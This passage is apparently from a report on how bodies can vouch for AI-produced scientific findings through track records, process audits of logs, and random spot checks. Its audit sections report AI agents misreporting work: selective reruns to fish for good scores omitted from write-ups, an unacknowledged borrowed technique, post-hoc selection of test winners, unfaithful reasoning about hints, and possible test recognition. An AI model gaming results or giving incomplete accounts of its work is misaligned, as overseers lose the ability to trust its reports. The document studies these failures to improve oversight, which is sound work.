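Hurricanes also provide a real example of a small share of cases being harder to predict. A storm intensifies rapidly if its strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots (56 km/h) in 24 hours. Rapid intensification accounted for about 10% of the NHC's Atlantic forecasts in 2025, an unusually high share, and was the main reason the official 48-hour wind forecasts were wrong by 13.7 knots on average, when the target was 10. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that from 2023 to 2025 human forecasters caught more cases of rapid intensification than the models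 in the comparison did. The NHC would have good grounds for relying heavily on the DeepMind model to predict where a storm will be in two days, but much weaker grounds for letting an AI model decide whether a storm is about to intensify rapidly.

### Missing failures and wrong answers

The hurricane record is easy to interpret because the National Hurricane Center publishes its failures as well as its successes. Its *Forecast Verification* (2026) lists the errors of individual official forecasts back to 1970.

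AI developers do not always do this. When OpenAI published ten mathematical advances in August 2026, it called them "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* quotes an expert who made the same complaint.

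OpenAI had disclosed more six months earlier. First Proof is a challenge in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems that they have solved but not yet published. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running the company's model on all ten problems. Readers knew the total, so they could count the failures. For the second round, the organisers ran all the tests themselves.

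How much missing failures matter depends on what happened to them. The share of problems that a system solves is different from the share of its released answers that are wrong, and a signatory mainly needs to know the second. Suppose two systems each attempt 1,000 problems:

- System A releases 100 answers, of which two are wrong. It has solved less than 10% of the problems, but only 2% of its answers are wrong.
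- System B releases an answer to every problem, and 100 are wrong. It has solved 90% of the problems, but 10% of its answers are wrong.

A body would be safer signing for System A's answers, even though System B would score far higher on most benchmarks. TechSpot reported that the model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts had tried about 4,000 problems. The problems it gave up on are no reason to doubt the answers it released.

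A track record based on published answers leaves out the wrong ones that somebody removed before publication. Suppose a company's experts check 100 answers, throw out 40 wrong ones and publish the other 60. An outsider who checked those 60 would find no errors and, by the 3/*n* rule, conclude that the error rate was at most 5%. That limit applies only to answers the experts have checked. If the company starts releasing answers without checking them, 40% of them will be wrong.

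### A new version, or new inputs

A track record also applies only to a particular version of a system. On 12 May 2026, less than 15 months after AIFS went into official use, ECMWF replaced it with version 2. A new version is usually better on average, but it may be worse at something the old one did well. A body can test the new version on the old questions, as long as its training data did not include the answers.

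A system can also go wrong when nobody has changed it. ECMWF (2026) describes in a set of slides how AIFS began with "very good performance" and then developed what staff called "rain pox", blobs of rain on the forecast map far from any real weather system. ECMWF had updated its physics-based system, which supplies AIFS with its starting conditions, and the update changed the soil-moisture values. AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall, which had done no obvious harm while the inputs were similar to earlier ones.

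ECMWF corrected the soil-moisture values and retrained AIFS to rely less on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores. Forecasters can immediately see that a blob of rain in a clear sky is wrong. But a similar error in the geological survey's earthquake risk estimates might change a town's figure from 2% to 4%, and nobody would notice.

### Harder questions

Sometimes a record gets better or worse only because the questions have changed. The NHC allows for this by comparing its track forecasts with those of a deliberately simple model called CLIPER5. It uses the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's motion, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. If the simple model's average error is *e*<sub>b</sub> and the real forecast's is *e*<sub>f</sub>, the forecast's skill is

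$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

per cent. In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts 48 hours ahead missed by an average of 53 nautical miles and had a skill of 72%, so the simple model must have missed by about 190.

In 2025, the NHC's track forecasts for the eastern Pacific broke accuracy records, but the simple model's errors were also 5–15% smaller than usual at most ranges, so the records were partly due to storms that were easier to forecast. In the Atlantic, the NHC's wind strength errors were 40–50% above average at the longer ranges. But a similar simple model for wind had errors up to 90% above average, so the forecasters coped well with a very difficult year.

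A mathematical society could do something similar by giving an older AI system the problems the new one has already been given. The society would learn how hard those problems were, but not whether the result it is now being asked to sign is harder than any of them.

### Results that people can check

The findings that people can check often aren't representative of those a body has to sign for. A geological survey can test forecasts of small earthquakes within months, since there are thousands of them. But a good record on those supports a forecast of the large earthquake that matters to the hospital only if small and large earthquakes behave alike in the relevant ways.

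Hurricane forecasts suggest that accuracy might differ between checked and unchecked cases even within one subject. The NHC's track forecasts are more accurate at every range when watches or warnings are in effect for the US coast. Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because forecasters then have more data, including from aircraft that fly into the storm. The same data help establish afterwards where the storm was. A record based only on well-observed storms would therefore make forecasts for the open ocean look better than they are.

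The standard of comparison can be biased too. When ECMWF judged short-range forecasts against maps of the atmosphere that the physics-based system had helped to produce, the AI ensemble seemed less accurate than that system. The disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF used measurements from weather stations and balloons instead.

### Systems that recognise a test

A track record would mean very little if the system behaved differently during tests. This has happened with much simpler technology. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, the cars emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed this.

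AIFS has no obvious opportunity to behave differently when tested, because it receives the same kind of data whether or not anyone will score the forecast. A language model that reads its questions might be able to tell a test from ordinary work, and might have learned in training to be more careful on tests, even without any intent to deceive. The best protection is to score the system's ordinary work, choosing which answers to check only after it has produced them. The NHC does this in effect, since it scores every forecast and there is no separate test to recognise.

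### The triple-A record

Rating agencies such as Moody's vouch for debts. They give their highest rating, triple-A, to debts they judge extremely unlikely to lose investors money. Companies with that rating had hardly ever defaulted. Before 2008, the agencies gave the same rating to huge numbers of securities made from home loans.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that rating in early 2010. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 downgrades by Moody's in 2007 and 2008 among tranches, the slices of such securities. Nearly a third of the downgraded tranches had been triple-A.

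The agencies' track record was a poor guide partly because the new securities were unlike the old ones. The agencies had little data on how the newer, riskier kinds of mortgage would perform, and little from periods when house prices were flat or falling. They also made wrong assumptions about how likely mortgages were to default together.

Suppose, for example, that a security contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and that its safest slice loses money only if more than 15 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 27,000. Now suppose house prices have a one in ten chance of falling across the country, and each borrower's chance of default is 23% if they fall and 3% if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5%, but the safest slice now has nearly a one in ten chance of losing money.

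If an agency had rated 300 such slices while house prices were rising, it would almost certainly have had a perfect record. That record would not justify a claim of "at most 1%" under the 3/*n* rule, because the rule assumes independent results and all 300 slices depended on the same housing market. The record would therefore provide no evidence about what happens when prices fall.

The mistake then affected collateralized debt obligations, which bundled the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and divided the bundle into new slices, many of them rated triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains that this created new demand for the riskier slices, which had been hard to sell.

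The Commission mainly blamed people rather than computer models for the crisis, and concluded that banks and agencies had too often let models replace judgement. At Moody's it found flawed models, but also too few resources for the work, a drive for market share, and pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day. The agencies could keep earning fees for years before a fall in house prices tested their ratings, whereas a hurricane forecaster who makes a bad mistake finds out within a week.

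Some of the evidence was available much earlier. The Commission found that major financial institutions had sampled the loans they were buying and knew that a significant percentage did not meet their own standards or the lenders'. They sold the securities anyway and left this out of many of the documents they gave investors. Somebody could have learned this by examining how the banks chose the loans, but not from the past performance of triple-A ratings.

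## What does an audit of the process show about the finding?

An audit of the process behind an AI finding can reveal problems that a good track record hides, as a review of banks' loan files could before 2008. Auditors can examine the process even when nobody can yet test whether the finding is true.

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, analyses the medical records of 20,000 people. It reports that patients on one blood-pressure drug developed dementia 15% less often than patients on other drugs. The agent's developer asks a medical society to endorse the result. A proper trial would take ten years, but the agent has saved its code, its data files and a log of what it did.

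### Five steps

1. *Fix the materials.* The auditors record the exact version of the model, its settings, the prompts, the data and the code. This exposes missing files, and data that changed halfway through. It cannot show whether the analysis was any good, but the other steps depend on it, because small differences in set-up can matter a lot. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered 65% of a set of very hard science questions correctly. The research group Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. It blamed differences in how people had run the test, but could not say which ones, because testers often do not report their prompts and settings.
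2. *Rerun the analysis.* If the 15% comes out again, the agent did not invent the number or copy it wrongly. A mistake in the code will survive, because the code will make it again. If the agent counted patients who died early as free of dementia, the auditors will do so too.
3. *Trace each claim to its evidence.* For every sentence in the write-up, the auditors look for the output or the earlier paper that supports it. They may find that the write-up makes a claim about "adults" when everybody in the data was over 65. They will not find out whether the hospitals diagnosed dementia correctly.
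4. *Count the discarded attempts.* Suppose the drug does nothing, and the agent tried 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The auditors can allow for attempts that are in the log, but not for any that the developer ran earlier and deleted.
5. *Compare the write-up with the logs.* This reveals omissions, such as 3,000 patients whom the agent dropped without saying so. It does not reveal a mistake that appears in the logs and the write-up alike.

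### What the logs add

Journal referees mostly see the finished paper, so they can do little to audit the process behind it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much difference records other than the paper make. They studied two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write the paper. The task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers invented the task, so it could not have been in either system's training data.

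They looked for four faults:

- *Choosing easy tests.* The systems had to pick from 20 data sets. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its choices came from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, whatever they were.
- *Letting test answers leak into training.* The researchers mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples at random, so an honest score could not be much above 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the answers. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs, after using only part of the data or making up its own, and its papers sometimes did not mention this.
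- *Reporting only the flattering measure.* The researchers found no evidence of this, although Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended on which one the instructions listed first.
- *Picking the winner after seeing the test results.* Both systems did this. The researchers took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then selected that experiment 49% of the time. Before the swap it had never done so.

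Luo and colleagues then gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. When the auditor saw only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. When it also saw the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The share of faults it caught rose from 47% to 78%, and the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44% to 30%.

Most batches of research are presumably not half faulty. Suppose that 100 projects out of 1,000 have a certain fault. An auditor who sees only the papers would clear about 554 projects, of which 53, or 9.6%, are faulty, hardly better than the 10% expected from clearing projects at random. With logs and code, the auditor would clear about 652, of which 22, or 3.3%, are faulty. This is an improvement, but the auditor would also flag 270 sound projects, which somebody would have to recheck.

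The figures may overstate how well the audit works. The two systems seldom or never committed some of the faults, so the researchers planted them by hand and edited the logs to match. Faults that arise naturally may leave less evidence, and an AI auditor may share blind spots with the system it audits. Even so, Luo and colleagues seem right to recommend that journals require logs and code with AI-generated papers, since this auditor was nearly useless without them.

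### Write-ups that claim too much

The fifth step remains necessary with more capable systems. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test of two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared their methods with a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

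The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 points too high. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

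Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The problem was what they left out, so an auditor who checked one sentence at a time might have passed them. The write-up from a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had the same problem. The model got the best score by adapting the human technique, which it had probably seen in training, but did not name it. The records showed that it had searched the code for the technique's initials.

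Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a claim that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, fewer write-ups would be misleading, but an auditor could not use the lower rate to identify them.

### A clean process and a poor result

An agent can also follow an honest process to a bad conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 for running the model, plus computing time for experiments. The human authors then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

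An audit would have found little dishonesty. The researchers read the logs and code and saw no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its results look better. It had abandoned attractive claims when its experiments contradicted them, and it supplied a script to reproduce all its results. Five times, a helper program started by the agent reported false or distorted results, but the agent caught them all before the final draft.

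The weakness was in the agent's judgement. One question was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The experiments were real and anybody could repeat them, but the conclusion did not follow from them. The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and because they already had their own answers to the questions, but this seems unlikely to explain a score of 1.

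An auditor who knows the subject might notice a leap like that while tracing claims to evidence, but no auditor can find an error that left no trace in the files. In the dementia study, perhaps doctors tended to give the drug to healthier patients, who would have had less dementia anyway, and the records do not include information on how healthy the patients were. The study could then pass all five steps and still be wrong about the drug.

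Suppose that 30 of an agent's 100 findings are false, 20 because the agent made a mistake and ten because the data were misleading. A perfect audit removes the 20. Ten of the remaining 80, or 12.5%, are still false, and further auditing cannot reduce that share. The audit does narrow the doubt, because the medical society would know to worry about who received the drug rather than about the arithmetic.

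### What to record, and how hard to look

An audit can use only the records that somebody kept. For each mathematical result that an AI laboratory releases, AGMAI wants the laboratory to publish:

- the name of the model;
- the prompts;
- the model's "chain of thought", or written reasoning, which may be a summary;
- the time it took;
- the estimated cost of the computing;
- how the laboratory came to use AI on that problem.

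A laboratory that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. AGMAI also encourages laboratories to release the model's unedited first outputs.

This is a good list for mathematics, where other people can check the proof itself. The medical society would also need the data, the code and every abandoned analysis. If 19 analyses of the same patients failed, that is a good reason to doubt a twentieth that succeeds, whereas failing to solve 19 mathematical problems is no reason to doubt a proof of the twentieth.

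How thorough the audit should be depends on what people will do with the finding. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built this idea into a framework for judging AI evidence, which it published as draft guidance in January 2025. The framework is for companies that use AI to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
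2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Write up the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

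In one of the FDA's examples, a company wants to use an AI model to identify patients who are at low risk of a life-threatening drug reaction and so do not need to stay in hospital for monitoring. The risk of using the model is high because it alone would decide who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. If the evidence for the model is inadequate, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test the model more rigorously, or give up that use.

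By the same logic, the medical society could accept a fairly light audit to say only that the drug deserves a trial, but it would need a much stricter one before telling doctors to prescribe the drug against dementia. The society should also copy the fourth step and write its audit plan before seeing the results, because auditors who choose their tests afterward can make the same mistake as The AI Scientist v2.

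### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Logs often contain pages of reasoning in plain English, but this reasoning may leave out things that influenced the system's answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

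Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used a hint. If models admit to using hints 25% of the time, and never admit to it falsely, then a mention of the hint in the model's written reasoning raises the probability to 100%, but the absence of one lowers it only to 43%. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a problem with a finding, but when it shows no problem, that is weak evidence that the finding is sound.

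An audit of the process does find evidence of misconduct quite often. In Epoch AI's 2026 test, both models' transcripts showed that they had recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that a model's reasoning nearly always revealed a hint if the hint was too complicated to use without working it out in writing. An auditor can therefore expect the written reasoning to reveal more about a long calculation than about a quick bias.

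This is a reason not to accept summaries, because a summary of Fable 5's reasoning might easily have left out the remark about fishing. AGMAI's list would allow such a summary.

Auditors also have evidence that does not depend on what a model writes about itself. Ordinary software can record which files an agent opened and which code it ran, as with GPT-6 Astra's search for the initials. Auditors can also test whether a suspected hint affected the result. If the developer's prompt to the dementia agent said that the company hoped the drug would work, they could delete that sentence, run the agent several more times, and check whether it still arrives at 15%.

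### When an audit becomes a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Many of these audits examined an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself. Power thought such audits could reassure people while giving them little information. The organisation may produce paperwork that satisfies the auditors and carry on its real work as before, or it may reshape the work around whatever auditors can measure.

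Kretschmer reviewed papers for an algorithms conference that required authors to disclose their use of AI. He found the rule too vague and full of loopholes to be useful, though it looked sensible. Authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few honest ones gave enough detail to help a reviewer. Kretschmer proposes making the rule stricter and more detailed.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied come close to Power's second danger. AI reviewers kept finding fundamental problems with the agents' papers. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, which made the papers easier to defend but less worth reading.

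A body can test whether its own audit is a ritual, much as Luo and colleagues tested theirs. It could mix 20 projects with known faults in with the real ones and count how many its auditors catch. If they catch only three, a clean report from them is very weak evidence that a project is sound. The body could also publish the number of findings that have failed its audit, since a count of zero would give readers reason to question the audit.

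### What an auditor needs to see

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished AI model will miss problems that arise earlier, during training or when a company uses the model internally. An audit of only the finished paper has the same weakness. In autumn 2026 two AI companies agreed to let outside evaluators see more. These evaluators assess the safety of AI models, but anyone who audits scientific findings would have to negotiate similar terms.

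Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR and states that evaluators need expertise and must not own shares in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

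In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the information could help other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore depend on METR much as Hardwig's patient depends on the cancer researcher, but they know which important evidence they are taking on trust.

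OpenAI's terms are tighter. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- For six weeks its staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought, along with many transcripts from earlier training and tests.
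- OpenAI must approve the staff, but does not pay them or Transluce.
- OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

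Transluce itself points out that this is not employee-like access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

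Von Arx wants interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots", and that reason applies to findings as well. Logs record what the agent did, but perhaps only an engineer at the company remembers that colleagues tested the same drug against another hospital's records and found nothing.

The medical society's auditors would need the raw logs, including failed attempts and unsummarised reasoning. They would also need access to the model, so that they could change the prompt and run it again, and permission to question the people who used it. They should choose which records to open, because the developer could leave out the awkward ones. They would need the right to publish their conclusions and to say what they were refused. If the developer withholds the abandoned analyses, the society can still report that the 15% is reproducible, but it must add that it does not know how many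 other analyses the agent tried first.

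## How much assurance do spot checks give?

In a spot check, people fully verify some of the findings in a batch, which can catch mistakes that a process audit misses. It works only for findings that somebody could check if they had the time. A mathematical society can pay a referee to work through a proof, but the geological survey can't fully check even one of its 400 earthquake estimates.

### Checking 30 results out of 372

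OpenAI's October mathematics came in 372 groups. Suppose each group contains one result, 20 of the results are wrong, and a society picks 30 at random to check in full. At two weeks each, the checks would take one referee more than a year.

If a batch contains *N* findings, of which *K* are wrong, and the society checks *n* of them, the chance that it finds no errors is

$$P(\text{no errors found}) = \binom{N-K}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

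The first term counts the samples that contain only correct findings, and the second counts all possible samples. With *N* = 372, *K* = 20 and *n* = 30, the society has an 18% chance of missing every error and an 82% chance of catching at least one. If only one finding is wrong, the chance of catching it is 30/372, or 8%.

| Results checked | Chance of finding an error if 20 are wrong | Chance if one is wrong | Most that could be wrong after a clean sample (95% confidence) |
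|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 82% | 8% | 33 |
| 60 | 97% | 16% | 16 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 27% | 9 |
| 186 | over 99.9% | 50% | 4 |
| 354 | 100% | 95% | 0 |

The last column comes from the same formula. If 34 results were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain no errors slightly less than 5% of the time, so an error-free sample is good evidence that at most 33 are wrong, or 9%. The 3/*n* rule would give 10%. The formula gives a slightly lower limit because 30 is a noticeable part of a batch this small.

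Spot checks are good at detecting a bad batch, but correcting only the errors they find leaves most of the errors in place. When 20 results are wrong, a sample of 30 contains 1.6 of them on average, so a society that corrected those and signed for everything else would still be signing for about 18 wrong results.

### Checking the important results first

Suppose 12 of the 372 results matter much more than the others, perhaps because programmers will use them or other papers depend on them. A random sample of 30 will include about one of the 12 on average. The society could instead check all 12 and use its other 18 checks on a random sample of the remaining 360. If one of the 12 is wrong, the society's chance of finding the error rises from 8% to 100%, assuming the referee doesn't miss it.

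The drawback is a weaker claim about the less important results. After 18 clean checks, up to 53 of the 360 (15%) could still be wrong. This is usually worth accepting, but the society should report the two groups separately. If it said only that it had checked 30 results and found no errors, readers would assume it had drawn all 30 at random.

### Fix the findings, then draw the sample

The formula works only if every possible sample is equally likely. Referees who choose for themselves may prefer short, readable papers, which may have fewer errors than the rest. A developer who can predict the sample could make the check even more misleading by having experts correct those 30 results but not the other 342.

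Election officials have a good way to prevent this. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) requires counties to upload their vote records by the tenth day after an election, along with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Three days later, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number with at least 20 digits. Officials enter this number into a published random number generator, which selects the ballots to check. Nobody can know on the tenth day which ballots will be checked, and altering a file afterwards will change its fingerprint.

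Lindeman and Stark (2012), on whose guide Colorado bases its sample sizes, add that observers must be able to verify that the sample was drawn fairly. This rules out letting officials choose the sample or drawing it with proprietary software such as Excel.

A society could copy nearly all of this. The developer would publish fingerprints of all its files, and the society would then roll dice in public to choose the sample. The society should count a sampled result as wrong if the developer withdraws or corrects it after the draw. Otherwise the developer could remove an error with a quick revision, like OpenAI's in October, before the referee reported it.

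### When to stop checking

The society needs to choose a rule in advance for when to stop sampling. Suppose the referees find one error among the 30, and the society corrects it and draws another 30. If 20 results are wrong and the society keeps drawing until a sample comes up clean, it has a 62% chance of getting one within five tries, even if it corrects nothing in between.

Risk-limiting election audits have such a rule. Auditors draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, and if they never get it, they count every ballot by hand. In Lindeman and Stark's simplest version, if a candidate reportedly won 60% of the vote, the auditors do the following:

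1. Start with a score of 1 and draw a ballot at random.
2. Multiply the score by 1.18 if the ballot is for the reported winner, or by 0.82 if it is for somebody else.
3. Stop and confirm the result if the score goes above 9.9. If it falls below 0.011, count all the ballots. Otherwise put the ballot back and draw again.

The 1.18 is twice 59%, the reported share minus a small allowance for error. If the candidate had actually won half the vote or less, the score would not tend to grow, and it would have at most about a 10% chance of ever passing 9.9. This 10% is the audit's "risk limit". *RiLACS* (2021) explains that if the reported outcome is wrong, the auditors will inspect every ballot with a probability of at least one minus the risk limit. The chance that the wrong candidate takes office is normally much smaller than the risk limit, because most reported outcomes are right, though people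 sometimes confuse the two.

Fourteen votes in a row for the winner would be enough to stop the audit. On average it needs 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, but 3,860 if it is 52%. The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots are needed. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots, out of 13.7 million, could have confirmed Barack Obama's win in California in 2008.

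In close contests, auditors need to check fewer ballots if they can compare each one with the machine's reading of it. Merced County, California, did this in 2011 for a mayoral contest with a margin of 194 votes. The auditors compared 198 of the 7,120 ballots, found no discrepancies and stopped.

Colorado Secretary of State (2025) reports that the state has audited every election since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by the voting system not working as intended. The checks are also quick. In the 2026 primary, officials set the random number on 13 July and the counties finished on 15 July (Yellow Scene, 2026).

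A society could use a similar rule to decide whether fewer than 5% of a batch are wrong. It would start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) for each correct result and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) for each wrong one. It would sign if the score reached 20. If 5% or more of the results are wrong, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The society could sign after 73 correct results in a row, or after 113 checks in total if it found one error. In the example with 20 wrong results out of 372, its chance of wrongly signing would be at most 5%, compared with 18% for a single sample of 30.

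Elections have one big advantage, since a full count of reliable paper ballots settles who won. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that the ballots are intact. A full check of 372 results would take one referee about 14 years, so a society whose score never reached 20 would probably have to decline to sign.

### One false step can ruin a proof

Checking a few ballots can confirm an election because the outcome is wrong only if many votes are wrong, whereas a single false step can make a proof fail. If a proof has 1,000 steps and one is false, checking 30 at random gives a 3% chance of finding it, and checking 900 still leaves a 10% chance of missing it. The proof may also leave out a case, which nobody would discover by reading individual steps. A body that has checked part of an ordinary proof has therefore learned very little about whether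 the theorem is true.

Random checks can be far more powerful when a single error affects many of the possible checks. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple example. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and multiplying two large ones takes a lot of arithmetic. Suppose an untrusted computer reports that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

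The last number should be 50. To test the answer without redoing the multiplication, a checker makes a random list of zeros and ones, such as (1, 1), and multiplies the second matrix by the list to get (11, 15). The checker then multiplies the first matrix by (11, 15) to get (41, 93). If the reported answer were right, multiplying it by (1, 1) would also give (41, 93), but it gives (41, 94), so the computer made a mistake.

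The list (1, 0) would have missed the error, because both calculations then give (19, 43). But however many errors there are and wherever they are, a check with a random list misses them at most half the time. The chance that a wrong answer passes 20 such checks is below one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method multiplies pairs of numbers a billion times, whereas 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications. If only one of the million numbers in the answer were wrong, looking at 30 of them would almost never find it.

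In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that any formal proof can be rewritten as a longer text, called a probabilistically checkable proof. A checker can test this text by reading the same small number of randomly chosen letters, however long the proof is. The test always accepts a properly rewritten correct proof. If the theorem is false, the test rejects whatever text the checker receives at least 99% of the time.

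Roughly, the rewriting turns the proof into values of polynomials, which are formulas such as *x*² + 3*x*. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less can agree at no more than 100 points. If a checker picks one of 10,000 points at random, the two will differ there at least 99% of the time. Rewriting a proof this way spreads the effect of a false step across the whole text, so the checker is likely to notice it almost anywhere. As in an election audit, the author must finalize the text before the checker chooses where to look.

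This does not help with a proof in ordinary English, because somebody has to formalise the proof first. Once they have, a program like Lean's kernel can usually check every step. It is more useful for calculations that take too much computing power to repeat. In principle, a developer could use it to show that its model gives 2% for the councillor's town, but not that the 2% is accurate.

### What checkers miss

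The calculations so far have assumed that referees notice every error in the results they check. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested this assumption in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, only 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

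Suppose each of the 20 wrong results among the 372 contains one error, and a referee checking it has a 30% chance of noticing the error. The chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 30 then falls from 82% to 39%. If the referees find no errors in the sample, nearly a third of the batch could still be wrong, compared with 9% if they notice every error. Referees whom a society pays to spend two weeks on one proof should do better than busy journal reviewers, but the society won't know how much better unless it also plants some errors for them to find.

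AI systems can now do some of this checking. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on Proofs and Prompts, summarises a study he and others did for MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of recent papers and search for counterexamples, which are cases where a theorem is false. Among 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, it reported a major error in about 6%. It reported an easily repaired error in another 30%, and in 28% it reported a theorem that was false only if taken too literally.

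Only two of 137 papers from August and September 2026 (1.5%) had a major error. Gehrunger thinks this is probably because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He also suggests that AI may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped write. A society would need to know how much each explanation contributes, because the first means the papers have improved and the second means the check has become weaker.

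A search for counterexamples also cannot find a gap in the proof of a theorem that happens to be true. Finding a counterexample disproves the theorem, but the search, unlike Freivalds's check, has no guaranteed rate of catching false theorems, so nobody can say exactly how much assurance it gives when it finds none.

### What counts as an error?

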